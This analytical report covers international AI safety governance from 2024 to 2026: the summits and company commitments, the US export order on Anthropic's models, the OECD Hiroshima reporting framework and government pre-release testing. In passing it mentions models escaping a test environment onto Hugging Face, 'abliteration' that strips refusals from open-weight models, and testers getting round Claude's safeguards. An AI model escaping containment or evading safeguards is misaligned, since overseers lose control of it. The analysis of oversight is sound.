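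Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024) quotes the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, as saying that the commitments would "ensure" transparency and accountability from the leading companies. That was too strong, since neither host could make a company publish information. His South Korean co-host, the minister Lee, made the more modest claim that no single country or company could make AI safe alone.

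The governments also adopted their own texts. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) lists ten countries and the European Union. It does not list China or the United Arab Emirates, home to three of the 16 signatories of the company commitments. Governments also planned to develop proposals on severe risks with companies and academics before the French summit, according to the British announcement *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. More organisations later joined the company commitments. The British government last updated its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened and the frameworks were due.

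### Paris and New Delhi

France called its event the AI Action Summit and gave much of the programme to investment, jobs and public uses of AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement had too little practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

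The companies made no new joint promise about severe risks in Paris, though some joined side projects such as a coalition on AI's environmental effects. Their main business there was the deadline set in Seoul, which most of the original 16 met. By then, the governments best placed to press the companies that missed it had different priorities. Nine of the signatories were based in the United States, whose new administration wanted less regulation, and France had not written the promise that fell due at its summit.

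India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. This time the United States and Britain both endorsed the governments' declaration. A group of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Indian companies such as Sarvam, made two voluntary commitments: to share anonymised findings on how people use AI, so that governments can plan for changes in jobs and skills, and to test models better in more languages and cultural settings. Both commitments are useful to a country with dozens of major languages, but neither covers when a company should hold back a dangerous model. Hosts influence what companies promise, and a promise made at one summit can disappear from the next summit's agenda even if nobody decides to drop it.

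### The export controls of June 2026

The US government issued its 12 June order to Anthropic three days after the company launched the two models concerned, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, which are rules on what goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad. American law can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

*AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reported that the order covered non-Americans inside and outside the country and cited an unspecified national security concern. Americans could have kept their access under the order, but Anthropic had to suspend the models for every customer, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were American. The company restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About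 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026).

Allied leaders were due to meet President Trump at the G7 summit in France within days. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told Chan that Europe, Canada and others could find themselves in "an extremely vulnerable position" if they were cut off from advanced models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". The worry was already evident earlier in June, before the order, when Canada announced a plan to help middle-sized powers develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies and the European Commission proposed measures to strengthen Europe's own industry.

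The order was a problem for safety work as well as for business. A government needs to be able to use a model to test it or to check what a company has said about it. An order that bars non-Americans would also shut out foreign governments' testers unless it made an exception for them.

### The lunch at Evian

The G7 leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June and discussed AI at their last working lunch. The guest list that Chan published included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the heads of six smaller companies: Cohere, Mistral, Black Forest Labs of Germany, Domyn of Italy, Sakana AI of Japan and Synthesia of Britain. Bitter adds that one Indian company took part and that every G7 member had a company of its own present. Bitter reads this as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the three best-known laboratories.

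*G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) identifies only one earlier G7 meeting of this kind, a session with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. Writing just before the lunch, Kirton thought it could help the allies as well as the companies. No G7 leader was an expert on AI, and the executives could tell Trump that the United States needed information from its allies to keep its own networks secure. The companies would then be acting as intermediaries between governments.

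The leaders' joint statement mostly assigned work to officials. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts were to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Bitter quotes an agreement on "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. The leaders also asked an existing group of cyber experts to improve information sharing, though only "as appropriate". None of this required companies to do anything. The leaders heard from the companies at Evian, but neither Bitter nor the news reports mention the executives making a joint promise like the one companies had signed in Seoul.

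Governments tend to carry out what they agree at the G7. Kirton puts members' compliance at 74% for their earlier commitments on AI and quantum computing and 91% for their 2025 digital commitments. But a government can easily comply with a commitment to share information "as appropriate", so the scores are weak evidence of how much information reached anyone.

The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give countries outside the United States access to advanced American models. Sources told Reuters that it would let G7 countries build stronger defences against hackers from rivals such as China (The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*). French President Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress within weeks (Bitter). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued for the partnership, saying that each side already used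 the other's technology and that their financial systems were connected (B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026)).

Such a scheme could benefit a partner country considerably. Its banks could look for weaknesses in their own software before attackers did, and its safety institute could run its own tests instead of relying on the company's results. But the American government would decide who counted as trusted and could presumably change its mind. A partner that relied on the models would then have a reason not to press that government, or an American company, about safety. In *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, Li (2026) made a related point about the summit as a whole, that the companies came to ask for global rules while American strategic interests were increasingly shaping those rules.

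### From a new organisation to an option

Canada wanted something more permanent than summits. On 22 September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international AI safety organisation (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). An organisation with its own staff could keep track of promises between summits, which no rotating host has done.

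The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, with the OECD taking part, and France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier models. Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) describes the statement in detail in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*, using the Japanese government's provisional translation. The statement lists several possible ways to improve coordination, including a dedicated high-level group, but does not choose among them or establish an organisation.

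The case for such a group is that the G7 already discusses the subject in too many places. The statement lists four existing channels: a working group of digital officials, another of national cybersecurity agencies, a group of cyber experts from finance ministries and central banks, and a group under the foreign ministries. If an AI agent broke into banks in three countries, the finance experts would hear from the banks and the cybersecurity agencies would study the attack, but the digital officials might be the only ones with regular contacts at the company that made the agent. A high-level group could bring these officials together in a day or two, if its members had the authority to share what they knew.

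The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before putting a model on the market. They covered loss of control as well as misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The statement calls for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. It also recommends using the work of existing bodies, such as the network of government institutes, the standards organisations and the OECD, in voluntary cooperation with developers.

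The statement contains no commitments or deadlines and gives no government or company a new task. A chair's statement is also weaker than a joint declaration, because it reports a discussion and members do not adopt it. That may have made it easier to include the United States, which took part in the meeting and rejects anything resembling global governance. Other members had their own reasons to prefer existing bodies. Akinai points out that a new organisation would have started a contest over who designed and led it, while building on existing work keeps the Hiroshima process, which Japan launched, at the centre.

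The finance ministers had made slightly more progress. After they met in Bangkok on 15 October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) notes that the ministers had not set a date.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. Heads of government and chief executives both signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and both took on commitments. The G7 had not obtained company signatures, and at Seoul governments had announced the companies' promises and adopted a separate declaration of their own.

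The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI. The nine that remain are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The wording also changed slightly. The Canadian version calls for quick results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch version adds verification.

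The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also promise to have a way to shut a model down, including during training and internal use, which goes beyond the Seoul text. This promise covers only operations "within their control", so it excludes copies of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The companies only "acknowledge" a related danger called abliteration, in which someone edits a downloaded model so it no longer refuses harmful requests. A firmer promise would have burdened signatories such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which publish open-weight models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them.

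The developers will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently admits no outside evaluators could argue that this wording lets it keep refusing them. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This commitment appears stronger, but its force depends on the country. The European Union has binding rules for frontier models, while the United States has no comparable federal law.

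The governments' own commitments are modest but fairly concrete. They will offer confidential channels for employees of AI companies to report serious risks without fear of retaliation. All the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. The repository could be the most useful part for a country with no testers of its own, which could then compare models without asking each company or the US government. Nobody has yet been assigned to run the repository, and it has no opening date.

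Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth, and notes that it sets no shared risk limits. At Seoul, each company at least had to set its own limit. The Paris Call refers to the Seoul commitments as groundwork, so it does not replace those limits, but it does nothing to make them more consistent across companies.

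Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did sign, making promises to nine foreign governments. Of the six companies that had signed the White House accord in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris. Microsoft had declined to sign the White House accord. A foreign host can evidently persuade some American companies to sign even when the United States does not.

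The Paris Call also has no Chinese signatory, whereas Zhipu signed the commitments made in Seoul. Britain may try to broaden participation again. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, which includes both China and the United States, when it chairs the group in 2027.

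## Company reports published by the OECD

The Paris Call promised a public repository of test results without choosing anyone to run it. Since February 2025, the OECD has run a similar repository, a website where companies answer a common questionnaire about how they manage AI risks. The answers describe practices and contain few test results. By 30 November 2026, the website held 60 reports, including at least one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Governments set up the system, but the companies write the answers and nobody checks them.

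### The Hiroshima code

The G7's leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, and the code followed in October. Its 11 actions are:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before release.
2. Find and deal with weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish what each system can and cannot do, and which uses suit it.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other companies, governments, civil society and academics.
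5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.
6. Protect models against hackers, intruders and disloyal staff.
7. Develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognise AI-made content.
8. Give priority to research that reduces risks to society, safety and security.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges.
10. Help to develop and adopt international technical standards.
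11. Control what goes into training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The G7 code covers all eight promises that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, and adds risk policies, standards and training data. Its fourth action, on information sharing, matters most to other governments. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) quotes the detailed wording, which covers "evaluation reports, information on security and safety risks, dangerous, intended or unintended capabilities". The paper also notes that none of the companies behind the Seoul commitments had explicitly endorsed the code.

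Italy turned to monitoring when it chaired the G7 in 2024. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), G7 members asked the OECD for a way to monitor voluntary use of the code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with outside experts and tested it from 9 July to 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations from 10 countries took part, including large technology companies, start-ups, universities and auditing firms. The framework opened on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit.

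### The questionnaire

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections. The 2026 version kept the sections and cut the questions to 31, though many have several parts.

| Section | Actions of the code | Questions in 2025 | Questions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 6 |
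| Managing risks and securing information | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Transparency about AI systems | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Governance and incidents | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Marking AI content | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety research | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Benefits to society | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The questions correspond only loosely to the code. None asks whether the company carries out a particular action, so a reader who wants to know about the fourth action, on sharing information, has to combine answers from four sections.

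The questions also cover practices rather than events. The 2025 form had a question on whether the company documents how it responds to incidents, but none on which incidents had occurred.

### From draft to publication

A company preparing a report must first decide how much to disclose. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an OECD blog post on the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), describes University of Tokyo researchers' interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants. Some companies had been unsure whether to write about particular models or company-wide policy. The companies also had different readers in mind, including international bodies, regulators, business customers, the general public and their own staff. The *HAIP Handbook* (2026), a University of Tokyo guide to preparing a report, says each company should decide for itself how much to disclose, "based on corporate values and ethics".

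Someone then fills in the online form and confirms that the answers are accurate to the best of the company's knowledge. The company has to answer every question, but it can answer "not applicable". According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the company is in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions, and that its links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers.

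The OECD publishes the report in full under the company's name. In a disclaimer on its register, it warns that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what companies send, and that taking part does not certify that a company complies with the code. A casual visitor could easily think otherwise, since an OECD site shows participants with their logos under the label "HAIP Brand".

The OECD can remove a company from that list for failing to report for over a year or, more broadly, for giving inaccurate information or acting in a way that did not match its report. Removal for such a mismatch would be a mild penalty for breaking a promise, but the OECD does not look for mismatches and would depend on a journalist, a rival or an employee to point one out. The rules do let it ask for supporting information in private, so it could check a company's answers.

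### Who has reported

Thirteen companies promised to take part when the framework opened, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Twelve of them were among the 19 organisations in the first batch, which the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced in April 2025. The thirteenth, Amazon, reported in October. By the end of the year there were 25 reports, and another 35 arrived in 2026. These 60 reports come from 44 organisations, 16 of which have reported twice.

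OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft reported in both years. Amazon has reported only once. Meta and xAI have never reported, although both made the Seoul commitments and signed the 2026 White House accord. Nvidia, which also signed the accord, has not reported either.

Developers can report only if they are in a country that belongs to the OECD or its AI partnership, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions. Neither does the United Arab Emirates, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a review by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The rule therefore excludes three of the 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments. The Emirates is one of 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process through its "Friends Group" but whose companies cannot report. The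 review recommends accepting those companies.

The participants' nationalities suggest that governments do much of the recruiting. Nine of the first 24 participants were from Japan, which started the process. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France chaired the G7 and hosted the launch of the new version. No organisation from Britain or Italy, which are also G7 members, has reported.

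Getting a company to join a launch is easier than getting it to submit a report. The OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged in May to complete the new questionnaire. By 30 November, only about 20 had done so. Amazon and Mistral AI, France's best-known developer, were among those that had not.

### Two answers to the same question

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported on 15 April 2025, the last day of the first round, and the times listed on the site are nine minutes apart. Bogen and colleagues counted 30 pages in OpenAI's report and 10 in Anthropic's. They found that reports ranged from 9 pages to 60, the length of Microsoft's.

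OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers a question about how the company tests a model to decide whether it is ready to leave development. According to the report, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers before releasing GPT-4o. The testers spoke 45 languages between them and had access to versions of the model for several months. The company also worked with the US and British government institutes and with two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo. The answer links to OpenAI's published accounts of some of these tests.

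Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, which refers the reader to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Most of its other answers take the same form.

OpenAI's answer is easier to check, because METR and the British institute could each say so if they had never tested a model for the company. The figure of 100 testers is weaker evidence, because the document supporting it also comes from OpenAI. The company also chose its own example, a model that was almost a year old by then, so the answer does not establish that later models received the same treatment.

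Anthropic's brevity does not mean that it discloses less overall, since the hub may contain a great deal. But Anthropic can rewrite the hub at any time, and the OECD's copy preserves only the reference to it. Anyone who follows that reference in 2026 may find different text from what was there in April 2025. This makes it harder to see what the company has changed, which is one of the main uses of a yearly report.

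The difference favours Anthropic on staff training. The company wrote that all its employees receive security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards, which any employee could confirm or deny. The two companies were equally unhelpful when asked whether they use incident reports to help identify risks, as both answered "yes".

OpenAI also said that it tests unreleased models in secure environments with restricted access, logging and monitoring. Fifteen months later, some of its models got out of a test and into Hugging Face. The description may well have been accurate when OpenAI wrote it, but readers could not judge from it whether the containment would hold.

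### The OECD's analysis

In September 2025, the OECD published its own study of the reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?* The study covers 20 organisations, although the OECD's website now gives the number as 25, which is how many had reported by the end of that year. The study summarises the organisations' answers under the seven headings of the questionnaire but does not test whether they are true.

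The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises findings that are mostly about differences between companies. Large technology firms had more advanced methods and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Most participants told users when they were dealing with AI, but few outside the largest firms had adopted watermarks or similar tools. An earlier OECD post, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, found that openness about training data was inconsistent.

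Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributed the wide variation partly to the unstructured form and noted that companies often cited European Union legislation as an influence. If that is right, some of the material the OECD collected describes work that companies were doing for a regulator anyway.

The evidence is weak for the summary's conclusion that "transparency is becoming a norm, not an exception". All 20 organisations volunteered, and organisations that volunteer to describe their safety practices are likely to have better ones than those that don't. The study is more useful as a catalogue of methods. For example, a start-up that has never set a capability threshold can see how several larger companies say they do it.

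### Version 2.0

The OECD released the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* on 28 May 2026, after a pilot in seven countries. Participants had asked for structured answers and for separate questions for different kinds of company. Each respondent now starts by saying whether it develops models, builds applications on them or deploys them, meaning it uses them in its own work. Each question lists the roles it applies to. Many questions have boxes to tick, followed by space for explanation.

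The OECD wanted more small firms and deployers to take part. Yasushi Masaki, its deputy secretary-general, said in the announcement that their participation would help AI spread across industries and firms of all sizes. There is also a safety argument for including deployers. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applications decides how much to rely on it and who can overrule it, and the model's developer may know nothing about either decision. But the announcement emphasises trust and adoption more than finding out what goes wrong.

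Several of the new questions are better suited to frontier developers than the old ones:

- How does the company decide when a severe risk becomes unreasonable? A note refers to the thresholds in the Seoul commitments.
- Who has the authority to deploy a model, and what evidence do they need?
- Does any government AI institute take part in the company's testing?
- What controls does the company place on agents, and can a person interrupt them?
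- Does it isolate its test environments and restrict their access to the internet?

The question about government institutes is probably the most valuable, because the institute also knows the answer and could object to a false one. The last question is relevant to the Hugging Face incident, but it covers only which measures a company uses, so a company whose isolation had failed could still tick the box. The form also doesn't cover how quickly a company would tell a foreign government about an incident, which was the problem in the Australian Medicare case.

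Tick boxes make companies easier to compare, but a company ticks the same box for "independent third-party red teaming" whether the outside test was cursory or thorough. The old form did not require companies to reveal that difference either, although its blank spaces gave thorough companies more reason to provide details. Companies without formal thresholds can also answer the threshold question by describing their general policies instead.

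*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the safeguards that companies publicly report, identifies a more basic omission in Version 2.0, which does not require a company to name the risks it faces or say which safeguard addresses which risk. A developer could report that it filters training data, limits access and monitors users without mentioning biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether it had any safeguard against them.

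Opening the framework to smaller firms could make the OECD's statistics misleading, though it need not weaken scrutiny of the largest developers. Only a handful of the 35 reports from 2026 come from companies that build frontier models. Others come from the advertising company Criteo, the Paris metro operator RATP and a South Korean school. If the next study finds that most participants have no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, that will be unsurprising and will reveal nothing about OpenAI or Google. The OECD now asks for each respondent's role, so it can avoid the problem by publishing separate figures for model developers.

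The OECD set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for reports to be included in that study. It published 31 of them on 2 October, but no analysis had appeared by early December. Anthropic and Google gave the second quarter as their reporting period, so the information in their reports was already three months old on publication.

### The case against self-description

Bogen and colleagues made the fullest independent assessment of the first round, reading 24 reports, collecting 110 survey responses and interviewing people who had designed the framework or might use it. They found that most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. They also suggest that companies under heavy public scrutiny may give less detail than they could, and rely instead on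 documents whose contents they control.

The survey reached people through LinkedIn and mailing lists, so it does not reliably show how well known the framework is. The criticism of the companies' answers rests mainly on the reports, which are public. Brookings discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among its donors, and one of the ten authors moved to Amazon's cloud business before publication. Those ties would, if anything, have encouraged a more favourable assessment.

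In the OECD (2025) press release, Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, argued that voluntary reporting gives companies common reference points, spreads good practice and reduces differences between national rules. Amanda Craig of Microsoft added that it could spare companies from reporting the same information in several formats. These benefits go mostly to companies. The OECD has never presented the reports as proof of safety, and a simpler reporting process does little to help a foreign government find out whether a model is dangerous.

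Participants say that writing the report was useful in itself, because legal, technical and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. According to the *HAIP Handbook*, the Japanese telecommunications group NTT treats risk management as an area for collaboration rather than competition. A company with that attitude has a reason to read its rivals' reports. But the evidence for the internal benefits comes from the participants, and a company could get most of those benefits by filling in the form without publishing it.

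Their strongest argument is against scoring. When researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants objected that rankings would discourage companies from taking part and reward those good at presenting themselves. The concern is reasonable, because a company that admits a weakness could rank below one that hides it. But the OECD could check facts without ranking companies, for instance by picking ten statements a year to verify. If a company claimed that a government institute had tested its model, the OECD could ask the institute whether that was true.

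Without such checks, companies have a reason to be vague. A precise statement can prove false and cause embarrassment or even legal trouble, whereas a reference to the company's own website is almost impossible to disprove. Bogen and colleagues want companies to state in their reports which parts an independent auditor has examined and what the auditor found. They also suggest that governments and large customers count a good report in a company's favour when they buy AI systems. That would give Meta and xAI a reason to report, and Anthropic a reason to give longer answers.

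## Government testing of models and the sharing of results across borders

A company can tell the OECD that a government institute takes part in its testing without revealing what the institute found. The institute has used the model, often before release, and knows things the company would not put in a public report. CAISI in Washington and UK AISI in London have both tested leading American models. They have shared some results with each other and much less with anyone else.

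### What a tester can learn

A released model refuses many dangerous requests. This makes it safer to use, but it also makes its dangerous capabilities harder to measure, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped. Developers therefore often give CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

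Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could help someone attack a power company's computers. It gives a version without safeguards a practice network to break into and compares its performance with that of older models. It then tries to trick the version that customers will get into doing the same thing. A model that is good at breaking in and also easy to trick is far more dangerous than one with only one of these traits. The model's developer would not want to publish the score or the tricks that worked.

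Some findings lead to quick repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and disclosed them publicly afterwards.

Governments can also test for things that a company is not allowed to know. Much of the information needed to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons is classified. In August 2025, Anthropic described how specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, had examined its models. The specialists then gave the company a list of warning signs that its engineers could lawfully see, which the engineers used to build a filter for suspicious conversations. Neither a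 private auditor nor the OECD could have supplied that list.

### The CAISI agreements

CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The companies agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

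The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025 and made it the industry's main federal contact for testing. According to MeriTalk, the administration also renegotiated the two agreements to reflect its own priorities. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. Officials have not explained which clauses changed, but they now describe the agreements differently. The 2024 announcement named the British institute as a partner, whereas the May 2026 announcement mentions no foreign government and lists "the state of international AI competition" among the things officials hope to understand better.

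On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies with which it had agreements, bringing the total to five. Meta was not among them. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. This number is hard to interpret because one evaluation might take a few days and another several months, but it does show that testing had become routine, at least for companies with agreements.

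Under a typical agreement of this kind, the company gives CAISI access to a model, before release if possible, and often also supplies a version without safeguards. CAISI tests abilities that bear on national security, such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. It is much less interested in bias or privacy, which the companies also promised to work on in 2023. Experts from other parts of the government may join in through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow for testing in classified settings, so an intelligence officer could learn of a result that the company's customers never see.

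The company can receive feedback and make changes before release. NIST describes these improvements as voluntary, so even if CAISI finds a serious problem, the agreement gives it no power to stop the launch. Another part of the government might have that power, as Anthropic learned in June, and the company knows this when it decides how to respond.

Publication is the weakest part of the arrangement. NIST did not promise in its announcement to publish results, and the public has seen only a small share of them. Readers often depend on what the company chooses to mention in its own report on the model. CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. In September 2025 it published a long comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. It needed no agreement with DeepSeek because anyone can download the models' weights.

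Even that source of information may no longer be available. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays an account from several people familiar with the matter that the administration had told a testing body linked to the Commerce Department to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The description fits CAISI. The evidence is second-hand but consistent with the secrecy that followed over the summer.

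### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The CAISI agreements left the timing of tests to each company. President Trump's executive order of 2 June proposed a common period of up to 30 days. He had postponed the signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Tech Policy Press noted that a May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributed the cut to reported lobbying.

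The order sets out several steps, which Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* summarises:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether its new model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model.
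4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, for example among companies that run power grids or banks.

General release comes after this, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. The delay has a defensive purpose. If a model can find flaws in banking software, a bank that gets it several weeks before thieves do can repair the flaws first. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the government's access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and that officials may build on tests CAISI has already done.

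Foreign governments have no assigned place in this sequence. The British institute might count as a trusted partner and receive a model in the fourth step, or it might have to wait for general release. The pass mark in the first step is classified, so an allied government can't tell how dangerous Washington thinks a covered model is.

#### Licensing in practice

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that companies need the government's permission anyway. Conner, who works on technology policy there, returned to the subject in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published by Lawfare, a legal affairs site. *What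 Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

Their argument rests on what happened after the signing. Ten days later the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress article treats Anthropic's experience as an implicit threat to every other developer.

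OpenAI's conduct is good evidence that the request influenced the company. It is weaker evidence about the framework, which officials did not finish until the end of July. No company has publicly tested whether taking part is voluntary by refusing a request and releasing its model on schedule. But a company that had seen Anthropic lose its newest products overnight would take a large risk by refusing. On this evidence, "licensing in practice" fairly describes the government's control over release dates.

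The comparison with an ordinary licence is too generous in one respect, because a licence applicant can read the criteria and usually appeal, while an AI company depends on an unpublished framework and has no obvious way to appeal. Conner worried that an administration could favour friendly companies or political groups when choosing who got early access, without anyone outside knowing, though he did not claim this had happened. The secrecy makes such a suspicion hard to confirm, and hard for an honest official to dispel.

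#### A framework that nobody may read

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework met its 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and went to court. In September the two sides narrowed the request to four items: the text of the framework, the terms on which companies take part in a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for these arrangements.

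On 30 October the government refused to release any of the AI framework records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an official index of the 30 withheld documents, totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page text dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified material, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite an agreement with the group in September.

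There is a reasonable case for hiding part of such a document, because a hostile government that knew exactly which hacking tasks the test contained could learn what American agencies worry about most. That argument doesn't easily apply to the steps a company has to follow or the legal authority for them. Allies have an interest in those parts too. One of the open questions Conner listed was whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which had become a practical question for Britain in September.

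### Britain's institute and its access to American models

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, and recruited staff from Google DeepMind and other leading labs. These hires helped companies trust it, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to let the institute evaluate frontier models before release, though it has no legal power to require this. It offers companies skilled testers and a second opinion from a government that has less reason than the US government to promote American products.

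The US and British governments agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing AI models. Their AI safety institutes then published two joint studies of American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Both studies covered biology, hacking and software development, and each institute ran its own tests. The institutes also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards and got round them in most cases. They found o1 broadly comparable to earlier models, except that it solved some cryptography problems the others could not.

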